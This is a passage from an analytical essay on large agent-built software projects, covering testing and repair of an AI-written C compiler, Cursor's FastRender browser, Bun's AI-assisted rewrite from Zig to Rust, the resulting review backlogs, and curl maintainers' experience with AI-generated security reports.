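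Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, investigated how deep the compiler's faults went. In someone else's earlier test, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one of the tools and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr found 11 bugs and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix each one and add a regression test. One bug could make the compiler treat −8 as −8 in unsigned arithmetic, where C wraps it to 4,294,967,288. After the fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from each tool, so the true failure rate for programs of that kind is very likely below 1 in 67,000.

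This partly answers Lattner's doubt. The compiler had bugs in areas the original tests did not cover, but its design was general enough for another agent to fix them once better tests were available. Regehr supplied the tests, reduced each failure to a few lines and rejected one bad fix, but did not read the repaired code. The random programs also cover only part of C. Regehr concluded that, for people who work on production compilers, Carlini's compiler "isn't even a useful prototype". Carlini built it to test the model's limits, so it was never likely to have regular users, and Lattner sees the maintenance of such software as an open question.

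### Cursor's browser

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents at Cursor wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, most of them on GPT-5.2 or similar general models. Nobody could redirect the agents during a run. The agents had copies of the official web specifications and could compare screenshots of their output with reference images.

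The browser, FastRender, could display Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub, though a little slowly. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building that part. Agents also used an existing library for some of the page layout. The aim was to build a browser from scratch, but Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. Unstated requirements like this also lower scores on benchmarks that include them, but on a much smaller scale.

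Lin also let agents commit small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed all the agents down. That is reasonable for an experiment but would be unacceptable in most released software. Early users had trouble building the browser. Lin, posting on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, said the build errors had since been fixed and agreed that some core parts should not have relied on outside libraries.

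Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, which puts it among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm, which sells the tool that produced the rating, used a general model to estimate that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase rated 4. It did not time anyone changing FastRender. In controlled experiments with smaller programs, similar measures of untidiness hardly predicted whether agents would succeed, and Lin reports that new agents could still make progress on the browser. The rating is therefore stronger evidence that people would struggle with the code than that agents would.

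Cursor never intended to release FastRender. The same post describes two agent projects that were closer to ordinary work:

- Agents moved Cursor's own interface from one software framework to another over more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The change passed the automatic checks but still needed careful review.
- An agent made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster. Cursor had merged that code and expected to put it into production soon.

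Lin does not report what happened to either project afterwards.

### Bun's move to a new language

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. Bun had persistent memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler can detect before a program runs. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account also advertises the company's model.

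The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the rewrite took 11 days and would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time. As far as Lockwood (2026) could tell in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, it also excludes the cost of the computers that ran the automated tests.

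Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then 64 agents translated the rest in about two days, but none of the code worked yet. Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and passing the tests took more than five further days. For most of the project, Sumner watched the agents' output and corrected their instructions when something went wrong.

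Two other agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection, then freed memory before the library had finished using it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The reviewers caught this fault, which Rust's own checks had missed when the code compiled.

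Bun's test suite contains about a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it could run on both the old and the new version. The checks recorded years of decisions about what Bun should do, so the agents did not have to work this out from vague instructions or absent colleagues. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, repeating the result requires a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code. The $165,000 does not include the cost of building those tests.

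A faithful translation also carries over the original design. Sumner plans to make the code more like ordinary Rust over time. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says Bun's code was already "Hacks on top of hacks" before Sumner had language models. Kelley created Zig, the language Bun abandoned, and is hardly neutral, but any such faults would now be in the Rust version too.

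### From merge to release

Bun merged the translation in mid-May 2026, but the first stable release came on 20 August, about 14 weeks later. Before that, the project had not gone more than six weeks without a release since 2022. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical account by Piirainen, a long-time user, lists release dates that the project repeatedly announced and then missed. The delay can't all be due to the translation, because the release also included many new features. But getting from the first line of Rust to a stable version for users took much longer than 11 days.

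The new version was in use before its official release. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on a very large number of computers. Bun's release notes (2026) report that version 1.4 passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older tool Bun aims to replace, uses up to 35% less memory, and fixes more than 2,900 issues. These figures come from Bun's maker, but anyone can run the public tests.

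In October, Sumner (2026) announced 166 more fixed issues and a new type checker in *Bun v1.4.3*. The following month, *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), a Japanese developer's record of upgrading two small projects, described four things that broke, all of which were fixed with small edits. At least one came from a deliberate tightening of the rules for settings files, so the list is weak evidence about errors in the translation.

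Bun is the best of these examples of production-complete work at scale, with real users and regular repairs. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar, later port to 800,000 lines of production Rust, which GitHub could not have afforded before agents. Both projects rebuilt working software, which gives agents a much clearer target than a new product would.

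| | C compiler | FastRender | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code | 100,000 lines | More than 1 million lines | More than 1 million lines |
| Time for the main build | 2 weeks | About 1 week | 11 days |
| Cost of the models | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars, by an outside estimate | $165,000 at public prices |
| Main check on the work | Public test suites and GCC | Specifications and screenshots | The existing product's test suite |
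| Purpose | Research | Research | Release to users |

These three projects can show that a result is possible, particularly when the code is public and people like Regehr can test it. Companies seldom publish their failures, so readers can't tell from these projects how often such attempts succeed.

### Review as the bottleneck

Agents can produce changes much faster than a project can accept them. On 9 July, Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account, and by 27 July there were 2,475, a net increase of about 67 a day. In August, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests across the project. Over the previous month, the automated account had made about 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Some of the open pull requests may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, so the backlog doesn't measure how much useful work is waiting for approval, but a person or another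 agent still has to sort through it.

Lattner cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests for software teams, showing that the most productive 5% of teams nearly doubled their output in a year while the bottom half stagnated. Lattner attributes the difference to how well teams use AI. This is a good sign for the leading teams, but the figures don't include the time they spent on review or how many of the extra changes later needed repair.

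The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have found checking contributions a burden even when the contributions are good. AI users mostly send them reports of security flaws rather than finished patches, and an expert must judge each one. In early 2026, many of these reports were worthless. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which lead developer Daniel Stenberg described a large number of poor reports, but also AI tools that found flaws others had missed. On 1 February, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

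By April, junk reports were no longer a problem and almost every report used AI to some degree, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog. In a later post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that more than one security report was arriving each day, double the rate of 2025, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". Stenberg was also working longer hours than ever. Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 April 2026 gives an example of the work. Stenberg had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then looked again and decided it was an ordinary bug.

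*curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), also on Stenberg's blog, reports that of 45 findings from an AI scanner, the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, so 91% pointed to a real fault. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability it warned about.
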